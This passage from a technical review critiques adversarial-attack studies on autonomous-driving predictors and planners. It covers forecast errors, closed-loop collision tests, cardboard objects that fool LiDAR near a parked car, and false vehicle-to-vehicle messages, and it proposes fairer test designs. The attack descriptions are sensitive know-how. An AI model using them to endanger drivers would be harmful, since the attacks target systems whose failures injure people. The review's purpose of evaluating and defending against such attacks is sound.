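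It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from misleading the predictor. The attack barely changes the car's history, so most of the unexpected movement comes after the forecast. No predictor could reliably tell from nearly identical histories which of two futures will follow. A useful control would keep the original history and add only the final swerve. If the forecast misses the collision just as often, changing the history made no difference, and the test shows only that a car can cause a collision by swerving at short notice.

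### Attacks optimised against the planner

A tester who cares about collisions can skip the forecast and search directly for movements of another car that make the ego vehicle crash. If $e_t(a)$ is the ego vehicle's position when the other car drives path $a$, the basic objective is

$$\min_a\;\min_t\lVert a_t-e_t(a)\rVert .$$

Unlike $e_t$ in the earlier formulas, $e_t(a)$ depends on the attack, because the planner reacts to it. The formula doesn't include the forecast.

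Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, applied this idea to SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two networks that turn camera images into a driving path. Searching with the full network would have required rendering new video for every attempt, so they copied the part of each network that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to feed it the true positions of nearby cars. The search uses this distilled planner in place of the full network. It steers another car towards the path the planner is expected to take, timed so that both cars arrive together.

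On ordinary scenes, 60% to 67% of the collisions the stand-in predicted also occurred with the real network, which collided in only about 1.5% of scenes overall. The stand-in missed a little under half of the real network's collisions.

No driver could avoid some attacks, so Seyam and colleagues kept a scene only if some ego path could clear the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. This filter removed 15% of attacks. In the scenes they kept, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50.

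The filter finds escapes using the attacker's whole path, including its future. An escape therefore shows that the crash was physically avoidable, but not that the ego vehicle could have predicted it. The attacks include cut-ins and head-on approaches, which are dangerous even when the forecast is correct. To attribute a crash to a wrong forecast, a tester would have to repeat the scene with a correct one and check whether the planner avoids the attacker.

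Seyam and colleagues separated detection from the steps that follow it. On NeuroNCAP, a simulated collision benchmark, the unmodified networks had detected the other car in about 96% of the episodes in which they crashed. Seyam and colleagues call these planning failures, but some may have been caused by prediction errors, because a network can detect where a car is now and still misjudge where it will go.

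Objectives based on a total driving score are even less specific. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, trained a traffic model in which up to two nearby cars act to lower the ego vehicle's score. All seven planners they tested scored lower, and the average fell from 70.2 to 67.5 out of 100. The average progress score fell by 4.6 points and the time-to-collision score by 3.6, but the collision score fell by only 0.4, and it improved for two of the planners. The attackers mostly obstructed the ego vehicle, so a lower total score under such an attack doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

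### When one network both predicts and plans

Some driving networks don't pass a forecast to a separate planner, so a tester can't measure the forecast's error or replace the forecast with a correct one. For these networks, the attack objective has to be based on the ego vehicle's own path.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks that score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the one with the highest score. Its attack, DERAIL, makes small changes to the front camera image. The attack's objective rewards three kinds of ego path: fast forward motion with little steering, sideways drift, and abrupt braking. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the attack raised the share of scenes with at-fault collisions from 1–11% to 26–51%. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but that figure is the highest rate of leaving the road.

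The comparison with other objectives is the most useful result for a tester, because every attack had the same limit on changes to the image. For DiffusionDrive, an objective that disrupted the network's internal image features left the collision rate at 1%, the same as without an attack. One that maximised the network's training error raised it to 21%, and DERAIL raised it to 38%.

The paper also reports that DERAIL succeeded in 100% of cases on every network, but that figure is weak evidence that the attack causes dangerous driving. In a separate test, the researchers digitally added patches to vehicles in the camera images. A patch with a random pattern also scored 100% on one network without raising that network's collision rate.

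DERAIL's objective doesn't include other road users' positions. It pushes the ego vehicle forwards, and some of the resulting paths run into whatever is ahead. In a smaller test on DiffusionDrive, removing the forward-motion term cut the collision rate from 63% to 41%. These collisions show that altered images can make a network plan a dangerous path, but not that it mispredicted where another car was going.

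## Running the planner under attack and comparing with unattacked runs

Running the predictor and planner together directly tests whether a wrong forecast changes the driving. Cao and colleagues did this with AdvDO, the attack that alters a car's acceleration and steering within realistic limits. They report forecast errors, planning-weighted errors and collisions, so readers can compare the attack's effect on all three.

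### From forecast error to collisions

The tests used the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Each forecast started from four past positions, half a second apart, and covered the next 6 seconds. The table gives the results for AgentFormer with a map. The weighted columns use the planning-aware versions of the same measures.

| Measure | Ordinary: no attack, attack | Change | Weighted: no attack, attack | Change |
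|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 1.83 m, 3.39 m | +85% | 1.38 m, 2.05 m | +49% |
| FDE | 3.81 m, 5.75 m | +51% | 2.76 m, 3.81 m | +38% |
| Miss rate | 28.2%, 44.0% | +56% | 20.5%, 32.9% | +60% |
| Forecasts that leave the road | 4.7%, 10.4% | +121% | 22.8%, 29.0% | +27% |

ADE rose by 85% and its weighted version by 49%, so the attack added proportionally less error for the road users that mattered most to the plan. The miss rate doesn't follow this pattern. The percentage changes also depend heavily on the starting value. For example, the share of forecasts that left the road rose by about 6 percentage points in both versions, which is a large relative increase from 4.7% but a modest one from 22.8%.

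Even without an attack, the weighted ADE is lower than the ordinary one. The weights described earlier are never below 1, so they can't lower an error. Cao and colleagues must have scaled theirs differently, so their weighted values in metres aren't comparable with the earlier examples.

They then ran two planners on attacked forecasts. The rule-based planner keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane, while the MPC planner considers many possible paths and can swerve. In the open-loop setting, the ego vehicle followed a single 6-second plan to the end. In the closed-loop setting, the planner replanned every 0.5 seconds. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150, with a 95% confidence interval for the rate.

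| Outcome under attack | One 6-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner: collision | 26 (12–24%) | 12 (5–13%) |
| MPC planner: collision | 10 (4–12%) | 7 (2–9%) |
| MPC planner: left the road | 43 (22–36%) | 23 (10–22%) |

The intervals come from a standard formula for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ scenes, with $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

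For 7 collisions in 150 scenes, $\hat p$ is 4.7% and the interval runs from 2.3% to 9.3%. The true collision rate in similar scenes could therefore be anywhere from about half to twice the observed rate.

The rule-based planner's fall from 26 collisions to 12 is too large to attribute to chance, whichever scenes the two settings have in common. The MPC planner's fall from 10 to 7 could easily be chance, even if all seven scenes with collisions were among the original ten.

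According to Cao and colleagues, the rule-based planner had more collisions than the MPC planner because it can't dodge a car coming head-on. The MPC planner can, but it left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and in 23 with it. Counting only collisions would make the MPC planner look much safer than it was.

### Why replanning helps

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a point 40 m away, where another car will stop across its lane in 4 seconds, and the forecast does not include this. A planner that never revises its plan drives into the other car. If the next forecast, half a second later, is correct, the ego vehicle has 35 m to stop and needs to brake at only 1.4 m/s². If the forecasts stay wrong for 3 seconds, it has 10 m to stop and must brake at 5 m/s². After 3.5 seconds it would need to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver.

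An attack on a planner that replans therefore has to mislead one forecast after another. Cao and colleagues searched for a single driven path $a$ that makes the total error over $L$ consecutive forecasts as large as possible:

$$\max_a\sum_{k=1}^{L}E_k(a),$$

where $E_k$ is the error of the $k$-th forecast. Further terms penalise paths that are unrealistic or come close to other cars. In the closed-loop test $L$ was 6, so the attack lasted about 3 seconds.

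The longer attack leaves the attacker less freedom because successive histories overlap. An attacker could choose 6 × 4 = 24 past positions in six separate attacks, but only about ten in one continuous path.

With replanning in AdvDO, the planner could correct itself, but the attack also had to spread its effect over six forecasts. Either difference could explain the fall from 26 collisions to 12. To separate the two effects, a tester could also run the six-forecast attack against a planner that never replans, and the single-forecast attack against one that does.

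Open-loop attack tests can also rank defences wrongly. Seyam and colleagues retrained driving networks on several sets of dangerous scenes, including one of their own, and tested them on Challenger, an open-loop benchmark that replays attacks. One network, DiffusionDrive, did better on Challenger after retraining on any of the three rival sets than after retraining on theirs. In closed loop, however, their set gave the lowest collision rate. Retraining on a rival set built in the style of Challenger left DiffusionDrive's closed-loop collision rate at 38.8%, no better than before.

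### The missing runs without an attack

Cao and colleagues don't report how often either planner crashed or left the road without an attack. The MPC planner collided seven times under attack, so the attack raised its collision rate in these scenes by at most 4.7 percentage points, and possibly by much less or not at all.

Planners often crash in simulation when nobody is attacking them, as one did even with perfect forecasts in the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives another example, using recorded Waymo scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. An ego vehicle driven by the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 19% of runs in replayed traffic, and in 46% when another car drove so as to lower the ego vehicle's score. The adversary therefore added 27 percentage points to the collision rate.

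The same paper tested a learned driving agent against several adversaries. The agent crashed in 13.9% of runs against one of them, called GOOSE, and in 16.8% of runs with no adversary, so GOOSE did not raise the collision rate. These adversaries change how another car drives and don't target a predictor, but a collision rate under a predictor attack also needs to be compared with the rate in unattacked runs.

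*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison for a different kind of attack, in which vehicles send false radio messages about their position, speed or identity. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 others acted on the messages they received. Every run used the same routes, vehicles and random seeds.

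The unattacked run had 66 collisions, and ten runs with different attacks had between 60 and 105. Four of the ten had more than the unattacked run, four had fewer and two had the same number. The attacks with fewer collisions probably did not make the roads safer. When one vehicle brakes a little earlier or later, it changes which vehicles meet for the rest of the hour, so some collisions disappear and others take their place. A count near 66 would vary by about 8 in either direction by chance, so only the increase to 105, caused by false speed reports, is clearly larger than that.

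Gaber and colleagues also counted the collisions in which a vehicle was acting on a false message. They found 17 in the run with 105 collisions. The run that combined all the attacks had 66 collisions, the same as without an attack, but 7 of them involved a vehicle acting on a false message. Encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds rose from 794 to 859 in that run. Attacks can therefore have an effect without changing the total number of collisions, although a vehicle that was acting on a false message might have crashed anyway. The study covers only one traffic scenario with one set of seeds.

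### Ten collisions with ordinary training, none with robust training

An unattacked baseline also matters when judging a defence. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, trained AgentFormer on both attacked and ordinary recordings, using a method they call RobustTraj. When an attack shifted positions by up to 1 m, this training reduced the error of the best of five predicted paths from 8.57 m to 2.86 m. Without an attack, the error rose slightly, from 1.86 m to 1.95 m.

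They then connected each version of the predictor to an MPC planner that replanned repeatedly, and attacked several consecutive forecasts. The ego vehicle crashed in 10 cases with the ordinary predictor and in none with the robust one.

The paper doesn't give the number of scenes or the number of collisions without an attack. If the robust predictor ran in all 150 validation scenes, zero collisions would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%. If it ran only in the ten scenes where the ordinary predictor had led to a crash, the limit would be 31%. Testing only those ten scenes would also miss any scene in which only the robust predictor leads to a crash.

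The paper's main attack may also have been unrealistically strong, because it limits only how far each position can move. The ordinary predictor's error was 8.57 m under this attack but 3.34 m under the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration. An attack restricted to paths that a car can drive might have caused fewer than ten collisions for the defence to prevent.

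The result is still encouraging because the defence cut the prediction error by two thirds and the collisions disappeared. A stronger test would count collisions over the same set of scenes for both predictors, each with and without the attack.

### Rear-end collisions in replayed traffic

Both planner tests used replayed traffic, so a car behind can't brake when the planner's car stops needlessly. Cao and colleagues show one rear-end crash of this kind.

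Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle stops in 10 m. If the following car is 20 m behind, it has 30 m before it reaches the ego vehicle. A replayed car covers that distance in 3 seconds and crashes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react still has 15 m left and can stop by braking at 3.3 m/s², so this crash happens only in the simulation. If the following car is only 8 m behind, the same driver has 3 m left after reacting and can't stop, so the crash would probably happen on a road too.

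A tester can check each rear-end collision this way, or repeat the scene with a following car that reacts.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reacting cars for training but replayed ones for testing. It argues that test results with reacting cars would reflect both the quality of the ego vehicle's driving and the quality of the model that controls the other cars. This is also a reason to use replayed traffic in attack tests, where a traffic model that yields too readily could hide a dangerous plan.

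Reactive traffic can also be more dangerous than non-reactive traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares agents from four training methods in rare, dangerous scenes, and for all four the average shortest time to collision was lower in reactive traffic. For agents trained on replayed recordings, it was 0.59 seconds in reactive traffic and 0.98 seconds in non-reactive traffic. Testers should therefore run both kinds of traffic and report the results separately. If an attack causes collisions only in replayed traffic, and all of them are from behind, the evidence for danger is weak.

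### Braking and merging in recent closed-loop tests

The 2026 attack through shared sensor data, described earlier, provides some of the clearest closed-loop evidence on braking. Zhang and colleagues simulated an ego vehicle that used GRIP++ for prediction and adaptive cruise control to set its speed. Under attack, the vehicle braked needlessly in 9 of 12 clear-road scenarios (75%). It lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, in one second, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², which is just above the 3 m/s² threshold for hard braking.

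In 4 of 10 scenarios, the 40% reported as having increased collision risk, the ego vehicle braked late for a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 seconds, and in the worst case the ego vehicle kept driving at 22 km/h until 0.1 seconds remained.

The 12 roads were clear, so any braking there was needless, which gives the test a natural baseline. The samples are small, though, with 95% intervals of 47% to 91% for 9 of 12 and 17% to 69% for 4 of 10. The attack also enters through perception, so these rates don't apply to an attacker who can only drive an altered path.

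The evidence for merges is much weaker. The same paper describes an attack on a merging car, but only in recorded data, where the false forecast placed that car within 2.3 m of the ego vehicle. None of the closed-loop attack tests described here has separate results for merges.

Merge tests without an attack can indicate what a baseline might look like. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), the ego vehicle tried to move into an occupied lane at about 3.4 m/s. It succeeded in 75% of runs with the proposed planner and in 37.5% with the weakest alternative. The paper reports 20 runs, but 37.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, so these rates must come from a different number of runs. In a separate on-ramp test, the proposed planner had no collisions, which, with 20 runs, is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 17%.

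A failed merge under attack is little evidence of harm if the planner also gives up on a quarter of its merges without an attack. A tester should record whether the ego vehicle merged, the smallest gap to the car behind, and how hard that car had to brake. The approaching car should yield in some runs and hold its speed in others, like the driver who won't yield in the on-ramp test. Replayed traffic covers only the runs where the car doesn't yield, because a recorded car never makes room for the ego vehicle.

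### A fair comparison

A fair test runs every scene several times with the same planner, traffic model, starting positions and random seeds:

| Run | The other car's path | Forecast given to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | As recorded | From the predictor |
| Random | Altered at random, within the attack's limits | From the predictor |
| Attack | Altered by the attack | From the predictor |
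| Attack, true future | Altered by the attack | The path the car will actually take |

The random runs show whether the planner is sensitive to any small change. Shifting each position independently would produce jerky paths that no car could drive, so it is better to vary acceleration and steering at random, then scale the result so that its largest shift matches the attack's. Each scene needs more than one random path, because an attack is the outcome of a search. AdvDO refines each path in 30 steps, so a tester might compare it with both the average and the worst of 30 random paths.

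The true-future run applies the replacement test described earlier to a whole drive. It is needed because another car moving 1 m closer may give the ego vehicle good reason to slow down, even with a perfect forecast. Cao and colleagues warn that a large change to a car's path can change what its movement means, making a different forecast reasonable. They showed 50 of their altered paths to five licensed drivers, who on average judged that 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. The true-future run is simplest when the attacking car follows a fixed path, because its future is then known in advance.

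Existing tests contain parts of this design. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) loads the same traffic recording twice. The first run records the ego vehicle's path, and in the second, another car follows the path most likely to cause trouble for the ego vehicle. Nie and colleagues ran planners in the same scenes and changed only whether the traffic was normal or adversarial. They counted any scene a planner failed to complete as zero in the average. This prevents a planner from raising its average by failing in difficult scenes, but an attack test should list software failures separately from collisions.

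*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the work on objects placed around a parked car, defines planning-response error as the average distance between the path the ego vehicle plans under attack and the path it plans without the attack. Like other measures of how much a plan changed, it doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a dangerous one, so it should accompany braking and collision counts.

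Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose peak braking has a standard deviation of 2 m/s² across scenes, but the difference between the attacked and unattacked runs of the same scene has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m/s². With 150 scenes, the standard error of the average difference is $0.5/\sqrt{150}=0.04$ m/s². If the attacked and unattacked runs used separate sets of 150 scenes, it would be $2\sqrt{2/150}=0.23$ m/s², almost six times as large.

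For collisions, let $b$ be the number of scenes in which the ego vehicle crashes only under attack, and $c$ the number in which it crashes only without one. Over $n$ scenes, the attack changes the collision rate by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If the attack had no effect, each of these $b+c$ scenes would be equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$. When $c$ is zero, $b$ must be at least 6 for chance to produce such a result less than 5% of the time. In AdvDO, the MPC planner had seven closed-loop collisions under attack. This result could pass the test only if at most one of those seven scenes also ended in a crash without the attack and no other scene crashed without it.

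The comparison should cover several planners, preferably within complete driving systems, because other parts of a system can cancel an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested agents built for a public CARLA competition. An altered input made one agent's learned model predict a left turn, but the agent's GPS-based rules overrode that prediction.

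The number of scenes needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an attack causes a crash in 3% of scenes that would otherwise have been safe, and prevents none. A test with 150 scenes has about a 30% chance of finding the six such crashes needed to detect the effect. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 270 scenes for each planner.

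## Checking what a reported collision or hard brake means

The sample sizes above assume that a crash means contact between two simulated vehicles. Some papers on predictor attacks use the word "collision" for a much earlier event, when nothing has moved and the ego vehicle is still planning. A "hard brake" can likewise be a plan that no vehicle carried out. To interpret such results, a reader has to separate five outcomes:

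| Outcome | What shows that it happened |
|---|---|
| A predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's plan | The forecast and the plan overlap at the same future moment |
| The plan changes | The planner's output differs from its output without the attack |
| The ego vehicle carries out a manoeuvre | Its speed and position, on a road or in a closed-loop simulation |
| The ego vehicle makes contact with something | A crash on a road, or overlapping vehicles in a closed-loop simulation, as in the AdvDO tests by Cao and colleagues |
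| A person suffers an injury | Crash and medical records; a simulation can only estimate the risk |

After a false threat appears, these outcomes usually occur in order, and the sequence can stop at any of them. The planner may already leave enough room, the next forecast may be correct, or the driver behind may stop in time. Suppose a false path crosses the plan in 60 of 100 scenes. If the planner starts to brake hard in 30 of those, the braking lasts long enough to matter in 15, and a following car hits the ego vehicle in a tenth of those 15, the average is 1.5 crashes per 100 scenes.

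When a forecast misses a threat, the car can crash without a predicted collision or a hard brake first, because the planner has no reason to react. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) call a missed threat a false negative and a wrongly predicted collision a false positive. Counting predicted crossings can reveal only false positives, so a low count doesn't show that an attack is harmless.

### A collision rate that counts predicted paths

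*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack mentioned earlier, which places objects around a parked car. The objects change the readings around the car from the ego vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector then estimates the car's position or heading incorrectly, and the tracker turns those errors into a false history. From this history, the predictor may forecast that the car will pull out into traffic.

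Lou and colleagues selected 100 nuScenes scenes in which the ego vehicle approaches a parked car, and added simulated objects to the recorded sensor data. They used Trajectron++ as the predictor and an MPC planner. In the abstract, they report a "collision rate of up to 63%".

This rate is the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path. Let $A_t^{(n)}$ be the area that the parked car is predicted to occupy at future step $t$ in case $n$, and $E_t^{(n)}$ the area that the ego vehicle plans to occupy. With $N$ cases,

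$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[A_t^{(n)}\cap E_t^{(n)}\neq\emptyset\ \text{for some } t\right].$$

Neither area shows where a vehicle went. The parked car stays parked, so the ego vehicle can't hit it at the predicted crossing point. The plan also appears to be the one made without the attack, because the attack's search checks for collisions against that plan. If so, a planner that slowed gently for every false forecast would have the same 63% rate as one that swerved into oncoming traffic.

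The rate also depends on how many times the attacker can query the driving system. The 63% comes from searches with up to 2,000 queries, and with 100 queries the rate was about 40%. When Lou and colleagues prepared the attack on Trajectron++ but ran AgentFormer in the ego vehicle, the highest rate was 31%. The search also uses the distance-to-plan objective described earlier, so it favours crossings over other errors.

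### When a changed plan counts as a sudden brake

Lou and colleagues also compared plans made with and without the attack. They ran the 100 scenes at four speeds, from half to one and a half times the recorded speed, which gave 400 plans under attack. They labelled each plan by its largest difference from the original:

| Label | Difference from the original plan |
|---|---|
| Sudden brake | More than 2 m behind |
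| Sudden acceleration | More than 2 m ahead |
| Lane change | More than 1 m to either side |
| Unchanged | Within all these limits |

The evaluation counts every label except "unchanged" as hazardous because the ego vehicle's original plan was to keep driving forward in its lane. By these criteria, more than half of the 400 plans became hazardous.

A plan can fall 2 m behind without any hard braking. If the ego vehicle slows at a steady rate $a$ for $T$ seconds, it falls behind its original plan by $\tfrac12aT^2$, so a gap of 2 m requires

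$$a=\frac{4}{T^2}.$$

The "sudden brake" label covers both gentle and hard braking. Falling 2 m behind within 1 second requires decelerating at 4 m/s², which exceeds the 3 m/s² threshold for a hard brake. Falling 2 m behind over 3 seconds requires only 0.44 m/s², which is closer to lifting off the accelerator. Braking at 3 m/s² for the whole 3 seconds would leave the car 13.5 m behind.

The lane-change label is loose too. A 1 m shift only brings the edge of a centred car to the line, while a full lane change takes about 3.7 m. The labels also don't account for the surroundings, so a plan that drops 3 m behind on an empty road gets the same label as one that does so with a lorry following closely.

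Predicted crossings and changed plans don't always occur together. With up to 100 queries, about 40% of the predicted paths crossed the plan, but more than half of the plans counted as hazardous. If both figures cover the same 400 cases, at least one plan in ten changed without a crossing, perhaps because the planner was keeping some distance from the predicted path.

### What the test car did

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues used a car with a LiDAR and precise satellite positioning. The car drove at about 5 or 10 km/h past a parked Tesla with pieces of cardboard near it. The Tesla was on the left in one set of drives and on the right in another. They recorded the sensor and position data, then fed it to the driving system.

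The objects, the parked car and the sensor readings were real, but the forecasts and plans came from recorded data and couldn't affect how the test car moved. An attack counted as successful if it shifted the plan by more than 1 m on average. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, with 4 or 5 successes in the 5 trials for each combination of side and speed.

The paper describes some of these results as emergency or sudden braking, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this in the *SoK* survey. The tests show that the planner produced plans to brake, but they don't show that a car braked because of the attack.

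The threshold for success doesn't require a hard brake either. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the same predictor and planner with six future steps, half a second apart. If the test car's plans had the same form, slowing steadily from 10 km/h to about 4 km/h over 3 seconds, a deceleration of about 0.5 m/s², would shift the plan by an average of 1 m.

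Even if the car had followed the plans, it might have braked only briefly. Lou and colleagues designed the attack to work when the car reaches a particular point, and they note that a car that brakes there may return to normal driving in the next few frames. The attack also depended on the car's route, succeeding in only 2 or 3 of 5 trials when the test car drove 1 m further left or right.

### Wrong forecasts that left the plan alone

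Lou and colleagues repeated the drives with the cardboard in random positions. None of the five trials on either side succeeded. In one example with the Tesla on the left, the predictor wrongly forecast that the car would move, but the predicted path stayed to the left of the ego vehicle and posed little threat. In an example with the Tesla on the right, the predictor correctly forecast that the car would stay still.

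The example on the left shows the difference between error and harm: the forecast was wrong, but the planner had little reason to respond.

The comparison with the designed attack is less informative about how much an error's direction matters, because the paper doesn't compare the size of the prediction errors in the two groups, and some random arrangements caused little or no error. The gap between 18 of 20 and 0 of 10 could be due to larger errors, more dangerous directions or both. A cleaner test would compare forecasts with similar ADE, some pointing towards the ego vehicle's plan and some away from it.

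Whether the planner brakes hard also depends on timing. In a preliminary experiment, the same team found an arrangement that made the planner brake suddenly, but when the ego vehicle approached faster, the predicted path no longer posed a threat.

### What the proposed detector reduced

As a defence, Lou and colleagues propose a detector that looks for turns no car could make. In a time step $\Delta t$, a car with speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and maximum steering angle $\theta$ can change its heading by at most

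$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta}{L}.$$

Assuming a wheelbase of 2.5 m and a steering angle of 1 radian, a car moving at 1 m/s can turn by up to about 18° in half a second. Under attack, a parked car's heading can appear to reverse from one frame to the next. The detector flags a scene if at least two frames exceed this limit, and it replaces the suspect readings with values extrapolated from earlier ones.

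The detector flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes and lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. The lower rate means that fewer predicted paths crossed the plan; it doesn't show that the detector prevented crashes. The average change to the plan fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.51 m to 1.15 m. The paper doesn't report how often the detector raises a false alarm in unattacked traffic, where replacing a correct reading could make a forecast worse.

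Another defence, running the perception model five times with random variations, reduced the same rate from 40% to 18% but required much more computing. Retraining the predictor on attacked data reduced it only to 35%. A tester would need to compare braking and contact in closed-loop tests to find out which defence makes driving safer.

### A follow-up with a similar headline rate

Yu and colleagues designed a version of the attack to last across several forecasts and tested it on 50 nuScenes scenes, without a test car. Their collision rate also counts overlaps between the parked car's predicted position and the ego vehicle's planned position.

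The new attack, by Yu and colleagues, reached a predicted collision rate of 64%. In the same scenes, the older attack by Lou and colleagues reached 42%, and there were no predicted collisions without an attack. Lou and colleagues had reported 63% in their own paper, so the two headline rates look almost equal even though the attacks performed quite differently side by side. The papers used different scenes, and Yu and colleagues allowed the older attack 1,000 queries, half as many as in the test that produced the 63%.

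The newer attack also changed the plan more, by an average of 2.39 m compared with 1.19 m. Yu and colleagues then ran the driving system at four successive steps. With the newer attack, the predicted path crossed the plan in an average of 53% of cases, compared with 26% for the older attack. This is evidence that the false forecast can persist, but the sensor data were recorded, so braking planned at one step couldn't slow the ego vehicle before the next.

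In these results, predicted crossings were also a poor guide to how much the plan changed. The older attack produced a collision rate of 42% at the point it was designed for, with an average plan change of 1.19 m. One step earlier, the collision rate was only 24%, but the plan change was 3.76 m.

One result in the supplement looks even more extreme. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects' orientation, the older attack still made a predicted path cross the planner's plan in 42% of scenes (21 of 50), but the average plan change fell to 0.13 m. At face value, the planner barely reacted. However, the accompanying text mentions a collision rate of 12.8%, which doesn't appear in the figure and may be a misreading of the 0.128 m plan change, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

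| Reported result | Outcome it measures |
|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues: collision rate of up to 63% | Predicted path crosses the plan |
| Lou and colleagues: more than half of 400 plans hazardous | Plan changes |
| Lou and colleagues: 18 of 20 test-car trials successful | Plan changes, using real sensor recordings |
| Yu and colleagues: collision rate of 64% | Predicted path crosses the plan |
| Yu and colleagues: average planning response of 2.39 m | Plan changes |

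Neither paper measured contact, injury or a manoeuvre made in response to the attack. Crashes have followed hard braking on real roads, so contact is a plausible consequence, but the reported rates don't show how likely it is.

To show that an attack causes a manoeuvre, a test needs a driving system that controls a vehicle. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) reports that using mirrors to mislead LiDAR caused false emergency braking in a vehicle running the full Autoware driving system. This attack creates false obstacles instead of false forecasts, so the result doesn't supply the missing evidence on predictors, but a similar experiment could.

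### Questions to ask of a headline rate

- What event does the rate count? The definition is usually in the section on metrics. "Collision" may mean an overlap between a forecast and a plan, and "success" may mean a plan that moved by 1 m.

- Did the ego vehicle follow the changed plan? If the system ran on recorded data, it didn't.

- How hard did the vehicle brake, and for how long? A deceleration in m/s² with a duration in seconds is much more useful than the label "sudden". The speed matters too, because a car travelling at 10 km/h can stop in 1.3 m at 3 m/s².

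- What did the ego vehicle hit, and who was at fault? In *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), a planner that holds a constant velocity collided in 18.4% of unaltered recorded scenes and 23.6% of adversarial ones. The at-fault rate more than doubled, from 8.0% to 17.3%, while the rate of other collisions fell. The total rate alone would hide most of that change.

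- How did the researchers choose the scenes? Both parked-car papers selected scenes that suited the attack, so their rates don't show how often a car would meet such a situation. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction errors lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios.

- Would a complete driving system have made the same forecast? According to Zhang and colleagues, Baidu Apollo smooths recorded movements before prediction and may skip prediction for objects that aren't moving fast enough. They argue that it therefore wouldn't forecast a path for the parked car at all. It also uses the neural predictor that earlier attacks targeted only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings.

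- Did other sensors have a chance to correct the error? A camera might still show that the parked car hasn't moved. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the *SoK* survey, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine several types of sensor.

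## Testing whether several predicted futures weaken an attack

Many attack results are based on only one predicted path per road user, usually the most probable. When that path is wrong, the planner may still receive the correct one among the other predictions. Whether this helps depends on how the planner uses the other paths and whether the attack changes the paths, their probabilities, or both.

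### Five ways to plan over two futures

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. A car in the next lane is 25 m ahead at 10 m/s, and the predictor gives it two possible paths, one staying in its lane and one cutting in. If the car cuts in, the ego vehicle must slow to 10 m/s before the gap closes, which takes steady braking at 2 m/s². Without an attack, the predictor gives the cut-in a probability of 0.10. An attack raises that probability to 0.55 without changing either path.

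In the table, $\pi_i$ is the probability of predicted future $Y_i$, and $c(\tau,Y_i)$ is the cost of ego plan $\tau$ if that future happens. The last formula comes from *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021). In that formula, $\tau_{0:t}$ is a short first action, $x_t$ is the ego vehicle's state at the end of that action, and $g$ is the cost of the best continuation for each future.

| Planner | Rule |
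|---|---|
| Likeliest mode | minimise $c(\tau,Y_i)$ for the most probable $Y_i$ only |
| Expected cost | minimise $\sum_i \pi_i\,c(\tau,Y_i)$ |
| Collision limit | minimise other costs, with a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ for futures in which $\tau$ hits something |
| Worst case | minimise $\max_i c(\tau,Y_i)$ |
| Contingency | minimise $\max_i c(\tau_{0:t},Y_i)+\sum_i \pi_i\,g(x_t,Y_i)$ |

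A planner that follows only the most likely mode holds its speed before the attack and brakes at 2 m/s² after it. Any attack that raises the probability of a cut-in above 0.5 has the same effect, so a very small change may be enough if that probability starts at 0.48. The most likely mode can also change without an attack. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that when a predictor gives its modes similar probabilities, their ranking may flip from one forecast to the next.

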